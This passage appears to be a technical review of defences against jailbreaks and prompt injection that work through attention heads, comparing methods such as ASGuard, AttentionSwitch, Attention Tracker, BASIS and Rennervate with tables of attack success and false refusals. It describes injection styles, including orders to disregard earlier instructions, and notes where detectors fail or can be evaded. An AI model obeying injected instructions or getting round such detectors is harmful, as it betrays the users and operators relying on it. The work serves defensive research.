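The average comes from 20 refused requests. The researchers tested 160 GCG prompts and 130 AutoDAN prompts, and scored the first 32 tokens of each answer by keyword matching. They also measured how many harmless AlpacaEval prompts the model began to refuse. These are the results with λ at 0.75:

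| Heads changed | GCG success | AutoDAN success | Harmless prompts newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 30.8% | – |
| Layer 4, head 1 | 11.3% | 30.8% | 0.0% |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 13.8% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| Both of these and one in layer 8 | 2.5% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Five heads | 0.6% | 0.7% | 8.9% |

The head in layer 4 had the largest effect in the analysis of GCG, but changing it did nothing against AutoDAN. The head in layer 10 helped against both attacks, but it accounts for nearly all the new refusals of harmless prompts in the three-head version. It may make the model more likely to refuse in general, whereas the layer 4 head seems to matter mainly for GCG's suffixes. Choosing heads based on one attack can easily miss those that matter for another.

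Stronger blending can also make the model refuse harmless prompts. With λ at 1, a selected head's output no longer depends on the prompt. Changing four heads this way stopped every AutoDAN attack, but the model refused 28.3% of the harmless prompts.

### ASGuard's fixed scaling vectors

Many models are known to refuse a harmful request but comply when the user rewords it in the past tense. Park, Park and Kang (2025) set out to repair this weakness in *ASGuard*. They used gradients to estimate which connections between a model's components matter most for its answer, both for requests where the rewording worked and for requests where the model refused both versions. They then looked for attention heads that mattered only, or mainly, in the successful attacks.

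Zeroing these heads' outputs lowered the attack success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with about 1 or 2 points for random heads. ASGuard instead learns a separate scaling factor for each component of each head's output. Training adjusts these factors to make the model more likely to refuse the harmful prompts, and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

Park and colleagues then fine-tune the model's weights on refusals with the scaling vectors in place. This is meant to make the model learn to refuse without relying on the vulnerable heads. They remove the vectors afterwards, so the finished model contains no rescaling.

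Each cell below gives the success rate of the past-tense attack, as judged by GPT-4.1, then the share of harmless prompts from the hard part of OR-Bench that the model refused.

| Model | No defence | Heads set to zero | Scaling only | Full ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% / 28.9% | 29% / 34.7% | 13% / 66.2% | 8% / 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% / 12.9% | 41% / 14.6% | 37% / 42.6% | 8% / 70.5% |
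| Gemma 2 9B | 38% / 70.5% | 34% / 73.6% | 26% / 72.4% | 19% / 88.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% / 43.5% | 22% / 45.1% | 17% / 48.8% | 9% / 69.2% |

Scaling accounts for most of the reduction on Llama, while fine-tuning accounts for most of it on Qwen. Scaling alone lowered Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 72.2 to 50.3, but the full method brought it back to 72.2.

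ASGuard raised false refusals by at least 17 points on every model, which is a lot for a repair aimed at one narrow weakness. A likely reason is that the scaling vectors are trained only on harmful prompts, so nothing in that stage rewards the model for answering harmless ones. The paper presents ASGuard as a way to limit over-refusal, and it does cause less of it than some alternatives. One version of ordinary fine-tuning stopped every attack on Qwen but made the model refuse 98.5% of the harmless prompts.

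This also makes ASGuard's success against other attacks harder to interpret. GCG's success rate against the Llama model fell from 15% to 1% after the model was trained on the past-tense attack. But a model that refuses much more readily would resist GCG better whether or not the selected heads have anything to do with GCG.

### How AttentionSwitch works

AttentionSwitch uses a single scaling factor for a head's whole output, but computes a new factor for every token of the prompt:

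scaling factor = exp(λ × tanh(*q* · *w* / √*d* + *b*))

Here *q* is the head's query for the current token, normalised to a standard size, and *d* is the number of components in it. Each head has its own learned vector *w* and number *b*. Tanh gives a value between −1 and 1, and λ is ln 5, so the factor lies between 0.2 and 5. A factor of 1 leaves the head unchanged.

AttentionSwitch can scale the same head differently in harmful and harmless prompts because its scaling factor depends on the query, whereas ASGuard uses the same scaling vectors for every prompt.

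Training has three stages. AttentionSwitch first learns scaling functions for all heads. It then gives each head a selection score and trains these scores together with the scaling functions, keeping only the top 20% of heads active at each step. Random noise in the scores varies which heads are selected. Finally, it fixes the set of heads and refines their scaling functions.

The model's own weights stay frozen. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so AttentionSwitch selects about 205 and learns roughly 26,000 numbers, compared with the model's 8 billion. Half the training examples are harmful prompts paired with refusals in the model's own style. The other half are harmless prompts paired with the undefended model's answers, which makes the defence less likely to refuse everything.

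AttentionSwitch rescales heads only while the model reads the prompt. The changes still affect the answer because the model keeps the altered keys and values and attends to them as it writes. Generation took an average of 202 milliseconds per prompt with the defence and 197 without it, a far smaller increase than DeTAM's.

### AttentionSwitch's results

Obidov and colleagues tested the method on five models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek 7B, OpenChat 3.5 7B, Vicuna 13B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained it on 30 or 120 examples. The harmful examples were plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts. The test used 2,115 other harmful prompts, split equally among plain requests and eight kinds of attack, six of which were not in the training data.

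The researchers compared AttentionSwitch with ASGuard, fine-tuning of the whole model, and LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead. They also compared it with DDPO, an earlier defence by some of the same researchers, which adds a learned vector to the input of one layer, much like an extra token.

The table gives averages over the five models, first with 30 training examples and then with 120. An attack counts as successful if WildGuard classifies the model's response as not a refusal.

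| Defence | Attack success | Harmless instructions answered | False refusals on XSTest | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 99.1% | 8.6% | 57.7 |
| AttentionSwitch | 3.4% / 0.9% | 97.7% / 96.8% | 10.1% / 13.0% | 57.7 / 57.7 |
| DDPO | 4.0% / 2.7% | 91.2% / 95.6% | 12.2% / 9.3% | 55.4 / 54.6 |
| ASGuard | 20.5% / 14.4% | 97.8% / 93.2% | 11.7% / 16.9% | 57.5 / 57.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 3.9% / 1.3% | 24.6% / 25.6% | 81.6% / 83.8% | 32.4 / 32.2 |
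| LoRA | 4.4% / 12.0% | 67.6% / 61.1% | 32.7% / 40.8% | 41.8 / 25.9 |

AttentionSwitch has the best overall balance, especially with only 30 examples. But its lead over DDPO in attack success is small, and errors by the judge, WildGuard, could account for much of it. A human annotator disagreed with WildGuard on about 4% of the replies to harmful prompts. DDPO also causes fewer false refusals with 120 examples, although it loses more general knowledge.

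The fine-tuning baselines are weak comparisons. Full fine-tuning reduced four of the five models to an MMLU score near 25, which is what guessing would give on four-option questions. Gentler training might have stopped fewer attacks but would probably have left a usable model.

ASGuard is also at a disadvantage in this test. It is meant for a single known weakness, and its original training set used up to 20 rewordings of each of 100 requests. Here it had to learn from at most 60 harmful prompts of three kinds. On DeepSeek, it reduced attack success only from 38.3% to 37.9% after 30 examples.

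The defence was weaker than average against some attacks. With 30 examples, jailbreaks written by people still succeeded 27% of the time on DeepSeek and 26% on OpenChat, even though the training data contained prompts of that kind. With 120 examples, these rates fell to 1% and 6%. These results all come from static tests. Obidov and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which succeeded more often.

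### Which parts of AttentionSwitch matter

The paper's main idea is to choose the heads and the scaling together. To test this, the researchers made one version that chooses the heads first and another that uses fixed scaling factors instead of query-dependent ones. The table gives the average attack success rate after training on 30 examples.

| How the method chooses heads | Factor depends on the query | Fixed factor |
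|---|---|---|
| Together with the scaling | 3.4% | 17.1% |
| Before the scaling | 7.3% | 19.2% |

Making the factor depend on the query matters far more than choosing the heads jointly. The exact choice of heads may matter even less than the table suggests. Training AttentionSwitch's scaling functions on the heads that ASGuard selects gave an attack success rate of 5.3%. ASGuard's poor results in this comparison therefore probably come more from how it rescales the heads than from which heads it selects.

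Scaling all the heads, with no selection, gave 7.7%, about five sixths of the total improvement over the undefended models. DeTAM similarly achieved most of its effect with randomly chosen heads. However, the selection isn't arbitrary. Any two training runs with different random seeds shared 71% to 79% of their selected heads, compared with 20% expected by chance.

Scaling each head by a single factor works slightly better than using a separate factor for each component of its output, as ASGuard does. Separate factors stopped about as many attacks but raised false refusals from 10.1% to 12.7%.

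Another experiment shows that AttentionSwitch doesn't need jailbreaks in its training data. When its only harmful examples were plain harmful requests, attack success was 3.6%, almost the same as with the mixed training set. The defence may therefore work mainly by making the model respond more strongly to signs of harm that survive an attack, rather than by undoing whatever a particular jailbreak does to attention. The paper doesn't check whether the heads that AttentionSwitch amplifies are the ones that attacks suppress, which would help test this explanation.

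### Why the published results don't rank the methods

AttentionSwitch's 0.9% is not directly comparable with the 1.2% that DeTAM reached on Llama 2, because the studies differ in their prompts, number of optimisation steps and judges. Even the undefended success rates vary widely between studies. For GCG on Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues measured 14% and Arai and colleagues 45%, both by keyword matching. On Llama 3.1 8B, the undefended rate for GCG was 9% in the AttentionSwitch study, 11% in the study by Hu and colleagues and 15% in the one by Park and colleagues.

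Many of these tests are also too easy to distinguish between good defences. On Llama 3.1 8B, AttentionSwitch reduced GCG's success rate to zero and ASGuard reduced it to 1%, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

False refusals look more informative. On XSTest, AttentionSwitch raised them from 7.6% to 13.2% on Llama 3.1 with 30 training examples, while DeTAM raised them from 32.0% to 66.4% on Llama 2. Rescaling heads might therefore do less harm to ordinary use than reweighting words. The difference might also come from the models, since Llama 2 already refused harmless prompts much more often, or from the training, since AttentionSwitch, unlike DeTAM, learns from harmless examples.

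A fair test would train two versions of the defence with the same model, heads and examples. One version would learn a change to the attention weights, and the other would learn a scaling factor for the heads' output. Any difference in the results would then come from the kind of change.

### Attention and the rest of the layer

Both approaches change attention, but each layer also contains an MLP, which processes every token separately. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* compares skipping only the attention part of selected layers with skipping the layers' whole output. A classifier estimates how much a prompt's internal vectors at each layer resemble those of known jailbreaks, and the system skips the parts that score above 0.7.

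The test used 100 jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless ones on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with the effects of its safety training removed.

| Part skipped | Jailbreaks that still worked | Harmless answers disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer output | 22 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Attention only | 39 of 100 | 8 of 100 |

A gap of 17 prompts is unlikely to be chance, and it suggests that much of what makes a jailbreak work lies outside the attention components. However, skipping a whole layer is a bigger change, and the study counts garbled or repetitive text as a successful defence. The model had lost its ability to refuse, so the method probably worked largely by disrupting its answers. The study doesn't report how many of the 100 jailbreaks worked when nothing was skipped.

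*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) also finds a larger role for the MLPs. The researchers built hybrids of related models to see which weights transfer refusals from one to the other. In both pairs of models, replacing the MLP weights restored substantially more refusals than replacing the attention weights. It also led to more over-refusal. In one test, a hybrid with all its MLPs replaced refused 11 harmless prompts, while the version with replaced attention weights refused none. MLPs usually contain most of a layer's weights, so some of this difference may come from replacing more of the model.

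Attention can still be a good place to intervene despite these findings. The MLPs may do much of the computation that produces a refusal, but they rely on attention for information about the request. When Park and colleagues compared successful and failed past-tense attacks, the same MLPs mattered in both, and the differences were in the attention heads. A defence could therefore trigger a refusal by changing a few heads, even if other parts of the model mostly produce it. DDPO's results show that a defence can also work without editing any heads directly.

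## Can attention reveal an instruction hidden in a document or tool output?

Prompt injections should be easier to detect than jailbreaks in one respect, because the software around the model can usually distinguish the user's instruction from the data. A detector can then compare the model's attention on each. This works almost perfectly on short prompts, but much less well in agents, which read long outputs from software tools, unless the operator has similar examples to train on.

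### The distraction effect

*Attention Tracker* measures attention from the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its answer. For each head, it sums the attention weights on the tokens of the user's instruction. In Llama 3 8B, certain heads attended much more to that instruction when the data was clean than when it contained an injection. Under attack, attention moved from the user's instruction to the attacker's, a shift the researchers call the distraction effect.

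They also compared several styles of injection. The simplest adds only the new instruction to the data. Others also add characters that suggest a change of context, an order to disregard earlier instructions, or a false statement that the original task is finished, and some combine these. The more often a style succeeded, the less total attention the user's instruction received.

As with jailbreaks, this is only a correlation. But a detector can work even if the shift in attention doesn't cause the attack to succeed, as long as the shift is common when there is an injection and rare when there isn't.

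### How Attention Tracker chooses its heads

Most heads don't show the effect clearly, so Attention Tracker first selects those that do. For each head, it computes

margin = (normal mean − *k* × normal standard deviation) − (attacked mean + *k* × attacked standard deviation)

The means and standard deviations describe how much attention the head gives the instruction on normal and attacked data. The method keeps the head if the margin is above zero. The default *k* is 4, which is very strict.

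Suppose a head gives the instruction an average of 0.60 of its attention on normal data and 0.20 on attacked data, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05. Shifting each mean four standard deviations toward the other gives 0.48 for normal data and 0.40 for attacked data. The normal value is still higher, so the method keeps the head. If the second standard deviation were 0.08, the shifted value for attacked data would be 0.52 and the method would drop the head, even though the gap between the means is the same.

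Choosing the heads takes very little data. The researchers used 30 random sentences written by GPT-4 as normal data and added a simple injection to each to make the attacked versions. The user's instruction was just to say a particular word. The researchers describe the method as training-free, although *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* points out that choosing heads from labelled examples is a form of training.

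In Llama 3 8B, setting *k* to 4 leaves about 0.3% of the heads (roughly three of 1,024). On deepset, a public collection of prompt injections, these heads gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all heads and 0.5 for guessing. Setting *k* to 3 left about 2% of the heads and did equally well, but setting it to 5 left about one head and lowered the AUROC to 0.869.

For a new prompt, the method computes a focus score by averaging the attention on the instruction over the selected heads. It flags the prompt if the score falls below a threshold. The public code differs slightly from the paper's formula: it divides the attention on the instruction by the combined attention on the instruction and data. This leaves out the opening marker and other formatting tokens, so an attention sink there doesn't distort the score.

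### Results on short prompts

The researchers tested the detector on deepset and on Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark that pairs five ordinary language tasks, such as spam detection and grammar correction, with injected ones. They compared it with two other methods that use a language model. One, the known-answer test, prompts the model to repeat a chosen word and ignore the data, then checks whether it still repeats the word. The other prompts the model to judge whether the data is safe. Each cell gives the AUROC on Open-Prompt-Injection, then on deepset.

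| Model | Attention Tracker | Known-answer test | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.49 |
| Phi-3 mini | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.66 / 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.45 | 0.57 / 0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.70 | 0.75 / 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.27 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.89 |

Two classifiers that use only the text each did well on one of the two collections. Meta's Prompt-Guard scored 0.97 on the first and 0.75 on the second, and Protect AI's detector scored 0.69 and 0.90.

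The deepset result is a little less natural than it looks, because the collection contains no user instructions. The researchers put the same artificial instruction before every prompt, telling the model to say a meaningless string. This instruction closely resembles the one they had used to select the attention heads. On the smallest model, they also tried 13 other texts in its place. The AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.98 and was highest with the text used for the main result.

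A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that an operator will find the right threshold. In *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) ran the official version of Attention Tracker on Llama 3 8B with 5,000 clean and 5,000 injected prompts. It classified 83.2% correctly, wrongly flagging 14.0% of the clean prompts and missing 19.5% of the injections. They don't report an AUROC, so the errors could come from a poorly placed threshold or a weaker signal. Their injections appear at random positions inside the data, whereas Attention Tracker selects its heads using injections at the end.

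### Do the heads and threshold carry over to agents?

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) notes that most studies that look for injections in a model's internal states use single-turn chatbots or injections in the user's prompt. Agents are a harder case because they may read a long list of bank transactions or messages in which one entry contains the attacker's instruction.

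*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* tested Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks. The researchers measured attention at the step where the agent reads the tool output containing the injection. They treated the user's task as the instruction and the tool output as the data.

They also used two larger collections. InjecAgent has 992 attacks on agents that use tools, but only 16 clean examples. LLMail-Inject contains attacks on an email assistant, taken from a public competition. It has no clean emails, so the researchers created some by having GPT-4o-mini remove the injections from 272 attacks.

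The study also introduces AttnDA, which replaces the average over a few heads with a linear discriminant classifier. This classifier adds up the focus scores of all heads, each multiplied by a weight:

weight = (attacked mean − clean mean) / (attacked variance + clean variance)

A small correction prevents extreme weights when the variances are tiny. If a head's focus score falls from 0.60 to 0.20 under attack and both variances are 0.01, its weight is about −20. A head whose score rises from 0.30 to 0.35 with the same variances gets a weight of about +2.5. A higher total means an injection is more likely. Attention Tracker would discard the second head, because it keeps only heads whose attention to the instruction falls.

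The table shows the average AUROC over the same five models. "Synthetic" means the heads or weights came from simple generated sentences like those in the original method. "Same collection" means they came from the same collection as the test data, but from a separate part of it.

| Test collection | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same collection | AttnDA, same collection |
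|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The original heads also work on deepset, and they work fairly well on LLMail-Inject. On AgentDojo they do little better than guessing on average, with scores from 0.39 on Qwen2 to 0.83 on Gemma 2.

AUROC covers all possible thresholds at once, so the study doesn't test whether a fixed threshold works on other data. But an AUROC near 0.5 means that no threshold would work well. In Llama 3, the focus scores of clean and attacked AgentDojo prompts largely overlap. On LLMail-Inject, an AUROC of 0.89 shows that a useful threshold exists, but an operator might not have been able to find it using other data.

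AttnDA's big improvement appears only on AgentDojo, and only after training on it. When the researchers trained AttnDA on the other public collections, its AUROC on AgentDojo was between 0.62 and 0.65. On the other three collections, Attention Tracker did slightly better than AttnDA once it selected its heads using matching data. AttnDA's linear classifier is therefore not a general replacement for the simpler Attention Tracker.

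The learned weights help explain why AgentDojo is different. In Qwen2, about 42% of heads gave the instruction a larger share of attention when an AgentDojo prompt contained an injection. These heads accounted for 27% of the total squared weight, compared with less than 4% in any other collection. The weights learned on AgentDojo were also almost unrelated in direction to those learned on the other collections, with cosine similarities between 0.06 and 0.17, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Weights learned on two random resamplings of AgentDojo had a similarity of 0.80 to each other.

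In agents, different heads respond to the injection, and some respond in the opposite direction, so the distraction effect isn't simply weaker. This evidence is tentative because it comes from one small model and only 51 AgentDojo prompts, split between training and testing. The 95% interval for AttnDA's AUROC of 0.94 is 0.84 to 1.00.

With so few examples, a more flexible classifier can easily learn details of one collection that don't apply elsewhere. The researchers tried a version on Qwen2 that also accounted for correlations between heads. After training on AgentDojo, its AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.92 on AgentDojo, but fell from 0.86 to 0.51 on LLMail-Inject and from 0.84 to 0.41 on InjecAgent.

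Attention still carried over better to new collections than another common signal, the last layer's internal vectors. A classifier trained on those vectors averaged 0.58 when the training and test collections differed, compared with 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.79 for AttnDA. The researchers suggest that attention contains less information about the particular words in a prompt, so a classifier is less able to memorise them.

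### Predicting whether the model will obey

Many injections fail even without a defence. If a detector rejects every prompt that contains an injection, an attacker can disrupt a service by planting instructions that the model would have ignored, because each rejection also stops the user's task.

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, therefore separate two questions: whether the data contains an injection, and whether the model will follow it. Their defence computes a ratio for every head:

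attention ratio = (attention on the instruction) / (attention on the instruction + attention on the data)

This is essentially the focus score from Attention Tracker's public code. Two sparse linear probes then take these ratios as input. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each head's ratio by a weight and adds up the results. "Sparse" means that training sets most of the weights to exactly zero.

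The existence probe learns to distinguish clean prompts from injected ones. The breach probe learns only from injected prompts, which the researchers label by running the model and checking whether it followed the injected instruction. BASIS rejects a prompt only if both probes exceed their thresholds. Once trained, the probes need only the attention weights computed as the model reads the prompt, so BASIS decides before the model starts to answer.

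Qin and colleagues tested BASIS on six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They used four tasks (sentiment classification, translation, summarisation and reading comprehension), each with 2,000 clean and 2,000 injected examples. They also varied the prompt template, the fixed text that the developer puts around the data. The plainest template contains only the task instruction. The strongest one also puts tags around the data, repeats the task instruction afterwards and includes an instruction to ignore any instructions in the data.

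The existence probe had an AUROC of 1.000 for every model and task, and so did Attention Tracker. A probe trained on one style of injection also detected the other five styles perfectly. However, all the injections are requests to output an exact phrase, and all end with the same formatting request, so the result doesn't show that the probe would detect an injected instruction for an agent to forward a file.

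The breach probe's task is harder. The table shows results for the templates that are easiest to compare, with 500 injected prompts in each row. A rejection is needless if the model would have ignored the injection.

| Model, task and template | Attack success without BASIS | Attack success with BASIS | Needless rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, sentiment, plain | 35.6% | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, sentiment, tags | 8.6% | 1.8% | 9.2% |
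| Qwen3-8B, sentiment, strongest | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, translation, plain | 88.6% | 9.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, translation, tags | 71.8% | 18.8% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, translation, strongest | 38.0% | 10.0% | 38.4% |

With the plain sentiment template, Qwen3-8B ignored 322 of the 500 injections. BASIS rejected only about 40 of those 322 prompts, whereas a perfect injection detector would reject them all. BASIS also stopped 170 of the 178 injections that would have worked.

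With the strongest template, which adds a few sentences to the prompt, the same model ignored all 500 injections on this task, so BASIS only had to let every prompt through. But with the same template, 190 injections still succeeded when Qwen3-32B was translating. BASIS missed 50 of them and needlessly rejected 119 of the 310 prompts where the injection failed. Translation may be harder because the model has to process every sentence of the data closely, including the attacker's.

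Averaged over all models and tasks, BASIS caught 93.2% of successful injections and needlessly rejected 18.4% of the prompts whose injections would have failed. Using two separate probes contributed very little, since a single probe trained on all prompts to predict whether an injection would succeed caught 92.9% and needlessly rejected 18.7%. The improvement comes from training on what the model did, because the existence probe's score was a poor guide to whether an injection would work (AUROC 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the breach probe).

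The two probes also use different heads. For summarisation on Mistral-Nemo, the existence probe used seven heads, mostly in early layers, while the breach probe used 149, mainly in the middle and later layers. An injection seems to leave a simple trace in the early layers, whereas the model's response depends on many later heads.

Qin and colleagues also use the breach probe to compare prompt templates before deployment, by averaging its predictions over a set of attacks. Across 144 combinations of model, task and template, the resulting robustness ranking matched the measured attack success rates almost perfectly (rank correlation −0.99). The ranking is of limited use, however, because training the probe already requires running the model on injected prompts, and a developer could count the successful attacks directly.

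BASIS needs separate probes for each model and task, although 100 labelled examples were enough for an AUROC above 0.95 on sentiment classification. A mistake by the breach probe is more serious than a needless rejection, because the injected text stays in the prompt. In an agent, an instruction that the model ignores at one step could still affect a later one, but these tests end after a single answer. The attacks in the table were also not designed to evade the probes, and an attacker who knows about the breach probe can get more injections past it.

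### Finding and removing the injected words

Rennervate, the defence by Zhong and colleagues, is designed to delete the injection so that the model can finish the user's task. It therefore has to detect the injection and identify which tokens belong to it.

The model first writes up to 32 tokens of an answer. For each token in the data, Rennervate collects the attention weights from those answer tokens in every head and layer. A network with fewer than a million parameters learns which answer tokens and heads matter most, combines their attention weights accordingly, and estimates whether the data token is part of an injection.

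Single tokens are easy to misclassify, so Rennervate averages each token's score with its neighbours' scores over a five-token window. It reports an injection only if it finds more than five suspicious tokens in a row. It then deletes the suspicious tokens so the model can process the cleaned data.

To train the network, the researchers built FIPI, a collection of 100,000 injected and 10,000 clean prompts covering 300 kinds of task. Each injection asks a simple question with a known answer, such as the name of a month, and the attack counts as successful if that answer appears in the model's reply. They kept 5,000 injected and 5,000 clean prompts for testing detection, and used 1,000 of the injected ones to test removal.

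| Model | Clean prompts flagged | Injections missed | Attack success before and after removal | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM 6B | 1.2% | 0.7% | 85.9% → 0.1% | 46.4% |
| Dolly 7B | 2.4% | 1.8% | 72.1% → 0.0% | 44.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 84.9% → 0.0% | 44.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.5% | 0.7% | 67.1% → 0.2% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 60.8% → 0.2% | 46.8% |

The win rate is how often a model judge chose the answer from the cleaned data over the one from the original data without an injection. A rate of 50% would mean no loss of quality, so the loss here is small.

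Other ways of removing or weakening the injections did worse than Rennervate. Having GPT-3.5 find and delete them left attack success at 9.3% on Llama 3, and repeating the user's instruction after the data left it at 29.1%. A version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to keep instructions and data apart did as well as Rennervate, with attack success at 0.3%.

Rennervate's detection accuracy on Llama 3 was 99.4%, compared with 83.2% for Attention Tracker on the same prompts. The gap reflects the training data as well as the methods, because Rennervate had learned from 100,000 prompts built in much the same way as the test prompts, while Attention Tracker had selected its attention heads using 30 sentences.

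Tests on five new combinations of tasks better show how Rennervate performs on unfamiliar data. Detection accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%, depending on the model and the combination. Detection was worst when Llama 3 had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing while an injection asked for a sentiment label. Rennervate missed 35% of these injections, and 23.9% of the attacks still worked after cleaning, down from 88.2%. On another combination, it flagged 21.5% of Falcon's clean prompts.

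Removing an injection can also fail to restore the original data. When the user's task was to correct grammar and the injection asked the model to compare two statements, win rates fell to between 2% and 17%. Zhong and colleagues explain that Rennervate often removed the injected command but left behind some of the text that came with it, such as the statements to compare. In grammar correction, one wrongly deleted word can also spoil the answer.

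To check this explanation, they repeated the test with injections that contained only the command. The win rates for grammar correction rose only to between 17% and 35%. For Llama 2 on a different combination, the win rate barely changed, from 9.8% to 10.6%, so leftover material can't be the main cause there.

Rennervate did better against two kinds of optimised injection absent from its training data, GCG and the related Neural Exec. Against undefended Llama 2, these attacks succeeded between 83% and 100% of the time, depending on the collection. After Rennervate's cleaning, GCG succeeded at most 7% of the time and Neural Exec never did. This was a static test, since neither attack was designed to avoid the detector.

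In one missed attack described in the paper, the model had treated the injected question as ordinary text and ignored it, and Rennervate flagged only two of the question's words. Misses of this kind do no harm. In a false alarm, the clean data was itself a prompt for a role-playing exercise and contained instructions. Manuals, recipes and to-do lists are full of instructions too, so they would make a useful further test.

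The software can delete suspicious text it has marked as untrusted, or the model can keep the text and give it less attention, as in the method by Shilov and colleagues.

### What it takes to read attention weights

Users of a closed model usually can't read its attention weights. Zhong and colleagues suggest cleaning the data first with a small open model, such as ChatGLM 6B, on a single consumer graphics card. This could work for obvious injections. But the small model's attention only shows what influenced that model, and the larger one may follow instructions that the small one ignores. The breach probe in BASIS depends even more on using the right model, since it predicts the behaviour of one particular model.

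The software also has to mark exactly where the instruction and the data begin and end, which is easy to get wrong. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* found that Attention Tracker's public code added a second opening marker to the prompt for some models, which shifted every later token by one position. The code also counted one token too many when it measured the instruction and the data. As a result, it summed attention over slightly wrong parts of the prompt. Zhong and colleagues used the official code before this correction, so these errors may have affected their comparison.

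The division is less clear in a deployed agent. Its prompt may contain a system prompt, tool descriptions, several user requests and the results of earlier steps. The developer has to decide which of these count as the instruction. The AgentDojo experiment avoided most of this difficulty by using only the user's task and one tool result, with no system prompt.

Memory use can be the biggest drawback of reading attention weights. Standard implementations can return the weights, but they store a full table for each head, with one row and one column per token. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, so a prompt of 2,048 tokens produces about 4.3 billion weights, which take up 8.6 GB at two bytes each. Doubling the prompt's length quadruples this figure, so a prompt of 16,384 tokens would need about 550 GB.

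The AgentDojo study measured a similar increase. Storing the attention weights raised peak memory from 1.7 GB to 9.6 GB at 2,048 tokens. A detector that used the model's internal vectors needed 2.2 GB. Because GPU memory was limited, the researchers used only two of AgentDojo's sets of tasks, which left them with 51 prompts.

Fast attention code, such as FlashAttention, processes the tokens in small blocks, adds each block's contribution to the output and never stores these tables in full. This makes long prompts practical, but it leaves a detector without the weights it needs. An operator who switches back to the standard code loses this advantage for every prompt.

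Most of the stored weights are unnecessary, though. Attention Tracker, AttnDA and BASIS use only the last token's row in each table. For Llama 3 8B at 2,048 tokens, those rows take up about 4 MB. Software could run the fast code as usual and compute the last row separately, which the AgentDojo study suggests as a future improvement. Rennervate needs one row for each of up to 32 answer tokens. That is still very little data, and the model computes those rows one at a time as it generates the answer.

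Methods that act before the answer add little computing time. Attention Tracker and AttnDA added a few milliseconds to reading the prompt, and BASIS adds two short sums. Rennervate has to wait for the model to draft part of an answer, and the model must start again if the data needed cleaning. Shorter drafts reduce the delay but make detection less reliable. On Dolly, detection accuracy was 81% with one answer token, 93% with two and 97% with four. In an agent, the software would also have to hold back any action in the draft until the check is complete.

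## Can a model be made to attend less to text it should not obey?

An operator can also protect a model without looking for injections. Heads of Security, a method by Shilov and colleagues, reduces the model's attention to all untrusted text, so the model can still use a document but is less likely to obey it. In tests, it stopped nearly all fixed injections and hardly affected ordinary prompts, but on one benchmark it almost halved the number of tasks the agent completed.

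### Steering attention towards an instruction

The idea builds on methods for making models follow instructions more closely. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA, which lets a user highlight part of a prompt. In selected attention heads, PASTA multiplies the weights on everything else by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. A highlighted instruction that starts with 10% of a head's attention ends up with about 92%.

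To select the heads, the researchers steered each head on its own in several tasks and kept those that ranked near the top in all of them. Llama 7B did best with 50 to 100 steered heads. Its average score on four tasks, including answering in a particular data format, rose from 67% to 86% when the researchers chose the heads for each task using only the other three.

Steering every head made Llama worse at the formatting task than no steering. Even when only selected heads were steered, a model could follow the instruction but neglect the rest of the prompt. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, steering raised the share of answers in the requested format from 29% to 92% but lowered the share with the right content from 25% to 19%.

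Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, steer every head, but more gently than PASTA. Their method, InstABoost, adds a constant *B* to the instruction's scores before the softmax, which multiplies the instruction's weights by *e*^*B* before rescaling. They tried multipliers of up to 20. PASTA multiplies the weights on all other text by 0.01, which is equivalent to multiplying the instruction's weights by 100. If an instruction had 10% of the attention, its share would rise to 36% with a multiplier of 5 and to 69% with a multiplier of 20.

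They also analyse a simplified model that applies if-then rules, some from the instruction and some from the rest of the prompt. If *m* instruction rules and *k* other rules apply at one step, the influence needed to override the instruction grows by a factor of roughly

(*m* × *e*^*B* + *k*) / (*m* + *k*)

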